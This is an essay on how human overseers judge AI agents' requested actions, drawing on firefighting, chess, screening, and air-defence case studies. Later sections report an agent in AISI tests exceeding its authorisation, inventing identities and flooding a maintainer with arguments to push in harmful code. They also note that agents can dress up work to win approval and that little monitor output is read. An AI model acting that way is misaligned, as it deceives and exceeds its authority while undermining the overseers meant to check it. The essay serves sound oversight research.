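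In another incident, ten years before the interview, a captain led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a routine fire. They sprayed the flames they could see in the next room, but the flames kept coming back and the heat did not drop. The captain, who had left the ear flaps of his mask open, noticed that the room was also strangely quiet. He said later that the fire "didn't react normally". He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon after they left.

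The captain attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the cue was the mismatch between this fire and the ones he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water went together. This fire was below the floor his crew stood on, so the water couldn't reach it and the room could be both hot and quiet.

The commander's plan depended on his understanding of the situation. Once he knew that understanding was wrong, he could rightly decide to leave without knowing where the fire was. If he was mistaken, leaving would also do much less harm than staying, because the crew could go back in after losing some time and perhaps more of the house.

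Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells the story with the whole crew safely outside a minute before the collapse. In the original account, the captain was still in the building. As his men left, they shouted that a colleague was missing. The captain had earlier sent that man out for a break, but he took the shout to mean the man was lost, and he stayed behind. When the floor of the next room fell in, he jumped out of a window. He had read the signs correctly and still nearly died, because nobody had kept track of who was inside. An overseer who stops an agent can make a similar mistake by forgetting other agents still working on the same task.

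One story can't show how well such a signal works. Klein and colleagues found only three decision points at which a mismatch made a commander reassess the situation. They did not count the times commanders withdrew unnecessarily, or the times a floor collapsed and nobody had noticed anything odd beforehand, so the signal's false-block rate and catch rate are unknown.

A commander at a plastics factory fire had a more precise expectation. He had his crew spray the place the smoke was coming from, and he expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. He could tell that his expectation had failed because he knew what sign to watch, how it should change and by when.

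The same commander seems to have been slower to accept a warning from someone else. He didn't know the factory had a much larger wing at the back. A captain on the roof reported that the fire there was getting out of control, felt the commander didn't believe him, and climbed down to repeat the warning in person.

### A fire that nobody recognised

A tank ruptured at an oil pumping station in midwinter, and the burning oil sent flames more than 50 feet high. Six small-town fire departments responded. None of their officers had seen anything like it, and for two days they could not work out what to do. "Our heads were like stone", one commander said. The fire took a week to contain.

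The table separates the decisions at the pumping station, which Klein and colleagues counted as three incidents, from the rest.

| | Other incidents (134 decisions) | Pumping station (22 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar situation | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Compared options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Invented an option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |
| Decided in under a minute | 116 (87%) | 6 (27%) |
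| Faced imminent loss of control or life | 92 (69%) | 3 (14%) |

Lack of experience is probably part of the reason commanders deliberate, but the last row shows that they also had more time for these decisions. They made most of them in groups too, where people have to discuss their options aloud. The table doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

The officers knew they were out of their depth and asked for help. The first specialists came from an oil company. They ignored the local chain of command and climbed the burning tank against the chiefs' advice. Their truck needed fuel and then froze, and they failed to put the fire out. Two men from another firm arrived later and knew at once what equipment to order and where to get it. This account comes from the local officers, who had disliked the first team. An overseer who escalates an unfamiliar request should look for someone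 who has handled that kind of case, because a job title doesn't guarantee that experience.

Someone who mistakes a new situation for a familiar one sees no reason to ask for help. Air-defence crews have made that mistake with fatal results.

### What the interviews cannot show

The study relied on the commanders' memories. Thirteen of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interview, and four had happened more than five years before. A commander who briefly considered a second option and rejected it might well have forgotten it. But the interviewers pressed the commanders about alternatives, and they firmly denied having considered any.

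The coding is a weaker point. Team members read and criticised each other's work, but they did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. They also had trouble distinguishing recognition from following a standard rule, and they put no decisions in the rule category. Some of the 127 decisions may therefore have followed ordinary procedure, which a less experienced officer could also have done.

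The biggest gap is that Klein and colleagues studied how commanders made decisions without assessing whether those decisions were right. They noticed some errors of judgement but did not count them. They presented the model as a hypothesis and said their data were not firm evidence for it.

The economist and blogger Jason Collins raises a related doubt in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power* (2019), his review of Klein's later book. He points out that Klein mostly shows experts doing better than novices who are completely lost. Comparing experts with a simple rule, or with a person who has basic training, would be a harder test. Psychologists still disagree about when to trust this sort of judgement.

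### Later tests on film and at the chessboard

In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) used helmet cameras to film 23 British commanders at 33 real incidents, which removed much of the reliance on memory. They classified what the commanders did as assessing the situation, forming a plan or acting. Two coders agreed on more than 95% of the sequence in three sample excerpts. At 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander's first step after assessing the situation was to act. Incidents averaged about 17 spells of action and fewer than six of planning.

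This fits the recognition-primed model, though a camera can't record a silently formed plan. In the model, commanders also expect certain developments and imagine an action's effects, but the filmed commanders rarely showed signs of looking ahead. They may have done so silently or not at all. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues did not judge the quality of the decisions.

According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short statement on his website, the model's most critical assertion is that the first option experienced people consider can be a plausible one, though not necessarily the best. Researchers can measure the quality of options in chess because experts and computers can rate every move.

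Later researchers cite an early test by Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, as evidence that skilled players think of their strongest move first. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, found this only among the very best players. They gave 34 players four positions, with 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others and four minutes to settle on a final choice. The ten masters' first move was better than their second and third, and extra time did not improve their choice. Weaker players did not tend to think of their better moves first, and they chose better moves with more time.

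The masters' moves averaged 3.75 on a five-point scale, where three meant a move that holds the balance and two meant an inaccurate move that might cause problems. The moves of the weakest group, who were still regular tournament players, averaged 2.60. But the evidence that choosing quickly harms masters' moves less than other players' is weak, since it comes from ten people and four positions and could be due to chance.

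Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 weaker players. The first move these players thought of was not significantly better than their later ones, and they kept it as their final choice only 37% of the time.

Most overseers are probably closer to these club players than to grandmasters, at least when judging the rare kinds of request that do serious damage. They also lack a chess player's view of the whole board. An overseer's first instinct to approve therefore deserves less trust than a veteran commander's first order, and it is worth taking a few more minutes to decide when they are available.

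### Saying in advance what should happen

People can learn to look ahead more often. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey spent about an hour teaching commanders to ask three questions before acting: why they were doing it, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks. They compared these commanders with others who had standard training, in virtual reality (46 people), at a training ground (10) and at a real house fire lit for the purpose (24).

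In all three settings, commanders with the new training were more likely to form an explicit plan before acting. At the house fire, they anticipated what might happen next 4.9 times on average, compared with 0.9 times for commanders without it. They also clearly anticipated more in virtual reality, but the difference was not clear on the training ground, where there were few participants.

Asking the questions did not measurably slow the commanders' response to surprises. At the house fire, those with the new training took 2.7 seconds to respond and the others took 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of twelve. Part of the effect may be that people who had just practised explaining their reasons aloud kept doing so. Cohen-Hatton and Honey did not test whether the decisions were better. Cardiff University's *Meet our innovators* (2018) nevertheless credits the research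 with transforming the national guidance on incident command.

An overseer can apply the second question by writing down, before approving an action, what should happen if the request is what it seems to be. In the shop's case, the overseer might expect the command to match about 300,000 rows and ask for a count before the deletion runs. Suppose the count is far from the expected number for 60% of harmful deletions and 5% of harmless ones. A count that is far off raises the chance of harm from 1% to about 11%, and a count close to the expected number lowers it to about 0.4%.

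If the shop keeps deleted records for two days, the threshold for approving is about 9%. The overseer would normally approve, but a mismatched count is enough reason to block the deletion. If the deletion is irreversible, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the overseer should block it even when the count matches, because the test is too weak to justify an irreversible action.

Overseers should have the expected result in writing before the actual result arrives, because people are good at explaining surprises away. Collins reports that when Klein reviewed 25 decisions that had turned out badly, 16 came from lack of experience. The next most common cause was missing information, followed by noticing a problem but finding a reason to dismiss it. As with tests, the agent shouldn't be the one to write the expectation.

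Alexey Grigorev expected the destroy command to remove only duplicates, and a list of what it was about to delete would have shown him otherwise.

The sign has to appear while there is still time to stop, and the PocketOS deletion left only nine seconds. When an action's effects show only afterwards, the overseer can have the agent do a small part of it first. The shop could delete the old records of one customer who first ordered eight years ago and ordered again last week. If last week's order disappears too, the overseer has lost one order and knows to block the rest. If it survives, the command probably uses the right date column, but it may have other faults that this customer's records don't show.

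## When an expert's intuition can be trusted

Chess masters' first ideas tend to be their best, unlike those of club players. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain such differences. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitive judgements went wrong. Klein, who led the fireground study, had spent much of his looking for ways to help executives rely on expert intuition. They report that they expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most.

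### Nurses who beat the blood test, and clinicians who lost to a formula

Some of the best evidence for Klein's side comes from nurses in intensive care units for newborns. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified the signs they had used. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a course for new staff. Kahneman and Klein don't say how often the nurses raised false alarms.

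Kahneman's doubts began in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

He could also point to a review by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with a formula's predictions. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and neither was more accurate in the other 65. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice because it costs almost nothing to apply.

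Inconsistency explains much of the gap. In a 1970 experiment, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher used each clinician's past judgements to build a formula that imitated them. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It had no extra knowledge, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores, which people often fail to do.

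The two bodies of evidence are compatible, partly because Klein's colleagues compare experts with other people in the same job, while Kahneman's compare them with the best available formula. A clinician can do better than a novice and still do worse than a formula.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation brings back a memory, which supplies the answer. This can work only when there are valid cues, meaning observable signs that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen. The person must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with fast, clear feedback.

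Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, because there are usually signs that a building is about to collapse. Picking shares does not meet it, because buyers would already have acted on any public sign that predicted a share's price, and the price would have moved. The cues don't have to be perfect, though. Poker players can't know the next card, but they can learn to recognise good bets because good bets make money over many hands.

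Practice with misleading feedback can make intuition worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them did develop typhoid because he had infected them, which made his hunches look very accurate.

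Experts may also be skilled at only part of their job. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Success at one task can make people too confident about another that looks similar.

Experts can't tell from their confidence alone where their skill ends. In Kahneman and Klein's example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. About half the students at top American universities and about 90% at some less selective ones get this wrong, although a few seconds' arithmetic would expose the mistake. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if all of it is weak. This may be why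 green ticks made participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study surer of wrong answers.

An expert's feeling that something is wrong deserves more weight than a feeling that all is well. An experienced person who senses an anomaly has noticed that the situation doesn't match a familiar pattern, as the fire captain did when the flames kept coming back. A feeling that all is well may come from skill or from ignorance, and the two feel the same. An overseer who knows the system well therefore has good reason to hold a request that seems odd, but little reason to approve one just because it seems fine.

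### Where formulas do better

According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms clearly outperform people in two very different situations. In the first, cues are so weak that people struggle to find them and can't apply them consistently. Lending is an example, because few borrowers default and it is hard to tell them from the rest in advance. Algorithms have largely replaced loan officers' judgement, and Kahneman and Klein consider the resulting decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. In the second, almost everything is predictable and people fail only because their attention lapses. Automatic trains at airports are an example.

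Reviewing an agent's actions involves both. Anyone who understands a command that wipes a whole disk can see the danger, so approving it is usually a lapse. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment saw clearly dangerous commands and approved most of them. The shop's deletion is more like a loan application, since the harmful and harmless versions may differ only in what one column means.

This supports using automated reviewers, but less strongly than the 136 studies might suggest, because a typical formula in those studies weighed a few measurements the same way every time, while an automated reviewer may judge similar requests differently. Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for using an algorithm, including a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. The last condition is hard to meet when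 the agents under review keep changing.

They want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, but they warn that people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge, a form of automation bias. People can also end up reviewing very little of the work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. That is about one flagged transcript in 2,000, read after the agent has acted.

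### Imagining that the plan has failed

Kahneman and Klein disagree somewhat about formal methods, but both like the premortem, which Klein developed. It takes a team through four steps:

1. The team describes its plan.
2. Everyone imagines that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster.
3. Each person spends two minutes writing down all the reasons why it failed.
4. A facilitator goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader.

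People can think of more criticisms when told that a failure is certain than when asked whether one is possible. A premortem also makes it acceptable to voice doubts, which teams tend to suppress once they have committed to a plan. These are good reasons to expect it to help, though Kahneman and Klein cite no trial showing that it leads to better decisions.

An overseer who answers a hundred prompts a day can't hold a premortem for each, because at two minutes apiece the writing alone would take more than three hours. The overseer does have time for one before approving a long plan, giving an agent access to a live system, or writing a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval. A team makes these decisions less often, and each affects many later actions.

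In the shop's case, the overseer has ten minutes, which is enough to do a short premortem on their own. They imagine that it is tomorrow morning and customers are complaining that last week's orders have vanished, then ask what went wrong. One likely cause is that the date column didn't mean what they thought, so they can ask the engineer who designed the table exactly what it records. If nobody answers, the overseer should still block the deletion, because imagining a cause doesn't establish whether it is real.

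The wording of such prompts may matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people question an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. People asked about the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether the work contained errors. People given a "what if" prompt, the one most like a premortem, were less accurate than even those given no prompt, and the least accurate overall. The participants were working on writing projects, not discussing a risky decision as a team, so the result is only weak evidence against premortems. But it does suggest asking what a plan assumes as well as how it might fail.

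### Do people who review agents meet the conditions?

Some dangerous actions look different from safe ones. Valid cues include a deletion that matches far more rows than expected and a request for access that the task doesn't need. But reviewers also rely on signs that mean little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence that an answer was accurate. A language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. An agent can also change how its work looks to get it approved.

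Knowing the subject only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors and members of the public made judgements about tutoring, sometimes with a label suggested by AI. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion made fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the wrong suggestions had misled even the trained tutors.

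Practice is harder to get, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who answers 100 requests a day for 250 days a year will see about 25 harmful ones in that year. If they stop 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, they will recognise three or four, far fewer than the number of sick babies the nurses saw.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, at least in visual searches such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise the share missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect as novices. Reading a command isn't the same as searching a picture, but a similar effect would help explain why people did so badly in Anthropic's experiment.

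Feedback may be the weakest point in the case for trusting an overseer's intuition. An overseer who wrongly approves an action finds out only if someone notices the harm and traces it back to the approval. If the overseer blocks a command, it never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done. Meanwhile, thousands of approvals pass without visible trouble, and each seems to confirm that approving was right. Like the typhoid doctor, the overseer can build up an impressive record that is little evidence of good judgement.

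Telling people after each decision whether they were right may not solve this. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which such feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets. Nearly all of the feedback confirmed that no target had been present, so people learned not to expect one. In a simulated breast-screening task, however, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a cancer. Fast, clear feedback is therefore not enough when harmful cases are rare. Overseers probably learn more from hearing about the harmful actions they let through than from repeated confirmation that they were right.

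Experience with one model may not carry over to the next, either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had long let agents use the open internet during hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Agents then took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 test runs. An overseer who has learned where one model tends to fail can likewise rely on that knowledge for too long after an upgrade, when the new model may fail less often and in less familiar ways.

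Knowledge of one's own system lasts longer. The engineer who designed the shop's table will know what the date column means whichever model writes the command. That part of the job meets both conditions, because the engineer has often run queries on the table and seen at once whether the results made sense. Sensing which of a thousand ordinary-looking commands will do serious damage does not meet them. Mitchell and colleagues add that existing skills fade as people leave more of the work to AI, so the engineer's advantage may shrink.

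### Practising on planted errors

If harmful actions are too rare to learn from, a team can plant fake ones. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. For agents, a team could show overseers a dangerous command that can't run, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The team can also use the planted actions to estimate each overseer's catch rate.

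In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter among similar shapes, and the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. In all four experiments, the students found more of the rare targets in the real displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. In one experiment, students searched for two different letters, and four fifths of the planted displays contained the same one. Their catch rate for that letter in the real displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, a letter that never appeared in the planted displays became no easier to find. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planting drew the students' eyes towards shapes that resembled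 the letter they had come to expect.

Overseers who practise on commands that wipe disks may therefore get no better at noticing a leaked password. A team should plant many kinds of harmful action, including ones taken from real incidents, but it can't plant a kind nobody has thought of. The practice also takes time. Becker and colleagues used one planted display for every three real ones in that experiment. At the same rate, an overseer with a hundred real prompts a day would get 33 more, adding about 18 minutes if each took 33 seconds. Fewer might be enough, but the benefit was smaller for targets they planted less often.

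Evidence from working screeners is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used planted images detected more threats than airports that didn't, but detailed performance data are secret. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case, though they could still help a reader working alone.

People may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right. In agent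 review, doubting a request helps only if the overseer then blocks, holds or escalates it. Practice should therefore measure whether overseers act on their doubts as well as whether they notice errors.

It isn't known how well the people who review agents inside AI companies would do on such a test. Pistillo and colleagues note that outside researchers have planted failures to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They add that reviewers would probably do better on a test than in their everyday work, since people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

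### A maintainer who refused

In one of the unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project. Such projects accept suggestions from strangers, and a maintainer decides which to include. The agent invented identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had switched off some safety filters for the test, so the agent wasn't running as it would for ordinary users.

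The maintainer had help from the person who first raised the alarm, whom Reuters (2026) identified as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to. When Demir posted a warning, the agent used two accounts it controlled to reply with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. He told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed his suspicion.

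Demir's first impression was right, but his confidence in it fell when two people seemed to disagree with him. Their agreement with each other added no evidence because both opinions came from the same source. Demir resolved the question by examining the code, which the agent's arguments could not change.

The circumstances also favoured careful review. Nobody had to decide within ten minutes, and the code stayed out of the project by default until the maintainer acted. The project would have lost little by refusing a harmless contribution. An overseer who must decide while a live system waits has none of these advantages.

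One success doesn't show how often maintainers catch harmful code. AISI considered the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. A message on the mailing list for developers of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, describes a worse outcome. A contributor had used AI to write incorrect fixes and answer objections to them, and the stream of justifications eventually wore a maintainer down into accepting a fix. An agent can generate another argument with almost no effort, but reading it takes the reviewer time and attention. Overseers in that position can stop debating and hold the request until someone has run an independent check.

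## Air-defence crews acting on unconfirmed identifications

Unlike a software maintainer, who can leave a stranger's code out of a project until someone has tested it, an air-defence crew may have only minutes to decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. If the aircraft is hostile, waiting could kill them. A false approval means shooting down a harmless aircraft, and a false block means letting a real attack through.

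The shop's overseer could refuse whenever the risk of harm was above about 0.1%, because a needless refusal did little harm. If wrongly holding fire would be as bad as wrongly firing, the same formula means a crew should fire whenever the aircraft is more likely than not to be hostile. Few overseers of agents face such evenly balanced harms, but some do. For example, an agent guarding a hospital's network might ask to disconnect a server that seems to be spreading an attack but also runs the patient monitors.

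### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The airliner was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes of what the ship's sensors had detected.

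The crew had reasons to expect an attack. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, in 1987, revised rules made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. Local orders also required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

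| Time (GMT) | Distance and height on the ship's tapes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | The radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Another operator sees a code linked to Iranian F-14s and reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
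| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, the captain starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

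The F-14 identification came from a transponder code, which an aircraft sends in reply to a radio query. The operator's equipment queried one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand to follow an aircraft. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The investigators thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never recorded that code for the airliner.

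A crew member then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the ship's large display. Anyone who looked up saw a firm identification and had no way of knowing that it came from one brief signal. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to show he had heard, but the identification stayed the same.

### What the crew believed and what the tapes recorded

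| | Crew reports and recollections | Ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | One linked to Iranian F-14s | Only an ordinary code of a type any aircraft can send |
| Height around the time of firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | More than 12,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The petty officer who most insistently reported that the aircraft was descending was sure it was an F-14, though his screen would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that this could be "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts evidence that doesn't fit it. They thought stress had contributed.

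The investigators also considered simpler explanations. He might have confused distance with height on his screen, or called out the falling distance and been misheard. They never settled the question. Expectation could have mattered in either case, because people who already believe they are facing an attacking fighter are less likely to question a report that it is diving towards them.

Some of the apparent misreadings may have been false memories. One supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, when it was falling into the sea. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's account of a descent, but it isn't clear that they reached that conclusion independently.

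The captain's main air-warfare adviser told him the aircraft was descending. The adviser had accepted reports of the descent without checking them, though his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them", he said afterwards. The large displays he shared with the captain couldn't show height. Another officer would normally have provided a second check, but the captain had rearranged the team, leaving someone with little experience in that role.

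### An aircraft that could not prove it was harmless

The captain had other reasons to be suspicious. The aircraft was heading towards his ship, didn't answer warnings and gave off no radar signals that could identify it. These were weak cues, because a harmless airliner might do the same.

Suppose an attacker would ignore a warning 95% of the time, and airline pilots busy with a climb would miss it 80% of the time. If the chance of an attack was 10% before the warning, getting no reply would raise it only to about 12%. Repeating the warning would tell the crew little more, because pilots who weren't listening to the channel would miss every one. The investigators thought this was probably what happened. They also found that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

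The aircraft was inside a civilian air corridor, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that an attacker might fly there to pass as a civilian aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes him as saying that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack. The aircraft's pilots therefore had to show that it was harmless, and they had few ways to do so.

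The base rate favoured a commercial flight. The Gulf had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, so more than 21,000 must have crossed the area since the last confirmed Iranian air force attack on shipping, five months earlier. An attack was more likely than usual during a gun battle, so the captain couldn't simply apply this average. But one of the crew had checked the airline timetable when the aircraft appeared, and the flight was running 27 minutes late, which is not unusual.

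Senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been approaching. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Both defended the captain's decision given the information he had. But if Crowe is right, the procedure was worse than it looked, because even accurate information about the aircraft's height and code would probably not have saved the aircraft.

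The crew of the Vincennes could not launch without permission from the captain or his deputy for weapons, so holding fire was already the default. The captain also referred the decision to the task force commander, who agreed that he could fire if the aircraft ignored a warning. But the commander had no live data feed and could not check the identification, so his approval added no evidence that it was correct.

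Another American ship, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and had better evidence. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was carrying Muslim pilgrims, and its captain had judged the aircraft no threat. The Vincennes had just taken command of the Sides, but the record of those minutes contains no request for the Sides' assessment.

The captain could have fired at 20 miles but waited more than a minute longer. The crew used that time mainly to repeat the warnings. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time for a check that can distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one. Before deciding whether to disconnect the hospital's server, an overseer should work out which reading would change the decision and check it directly, instead of asking someone who has seen only the agent's summary.

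Crowe similarly recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report that changes the picture just as the captain is about to fire. The US Department of Defense investigators also recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large displays, find a way to make transponder queries follow the selected aircraft, and train crews with targets that behave like airliners. They recommended no change to the rules of engagement. Crist said he would correct the order requiring all aircraft from Iran to be labelled as assumed enemies. According to Kahneman and Klein, the disaster led the Navy to start a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

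### Patriot crews who trusted the software

The crew of the Vincennes misreported correct instrument readings. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, made the opposite mistake by trusting software that was wrong.

Patriot's radar detects an object, and its software classifies the object by comparing its flight pattern with stored criteria. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes it.

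Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that an engineer told him the designers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where there are many more friendly aircraft to confuse with targets. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

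That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army came out of the war very confident in automatic firing, then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that he was right, but other investigators later reached similar conclusions about trust.

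The first mistaken Patriot shot in 2003 destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. It happened at 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time, as the jet was returning to base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The transponder that should have identified it as friendly wasn't working. As the jet descended, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

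The crew had about a minute to decide. The British board of inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But the crew believed a missile was coming straight at them, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

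An operator needs a reason to think the software's answer is wrong before rejecting it. Patriot crews had to find one quickly, with little information except what the system gave them. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. If operators always accept the software's answer, it makes little difference whether the system fires only when they press a button or fires unless they press one to stop it.

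Long periods without incident make this harder. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for that long, then understand an unfamiliar situation and intervene correctly within a minute.

### A hold that released the missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, which stopped it from firing. This let them withhold permission to fire, although the software did not record that they were doing so.

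Radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

An overseer could create the same problem by stopping an agent's deletion indirectly. If they take away the agent's database password, the deletion is still waiting to run, and it may do so when a colleague restores the password to let the agent write a report. The overseer should block the deletion itself, and restoring access should not count as approving it.

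An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to.

### More control for operators, and whether they can use it

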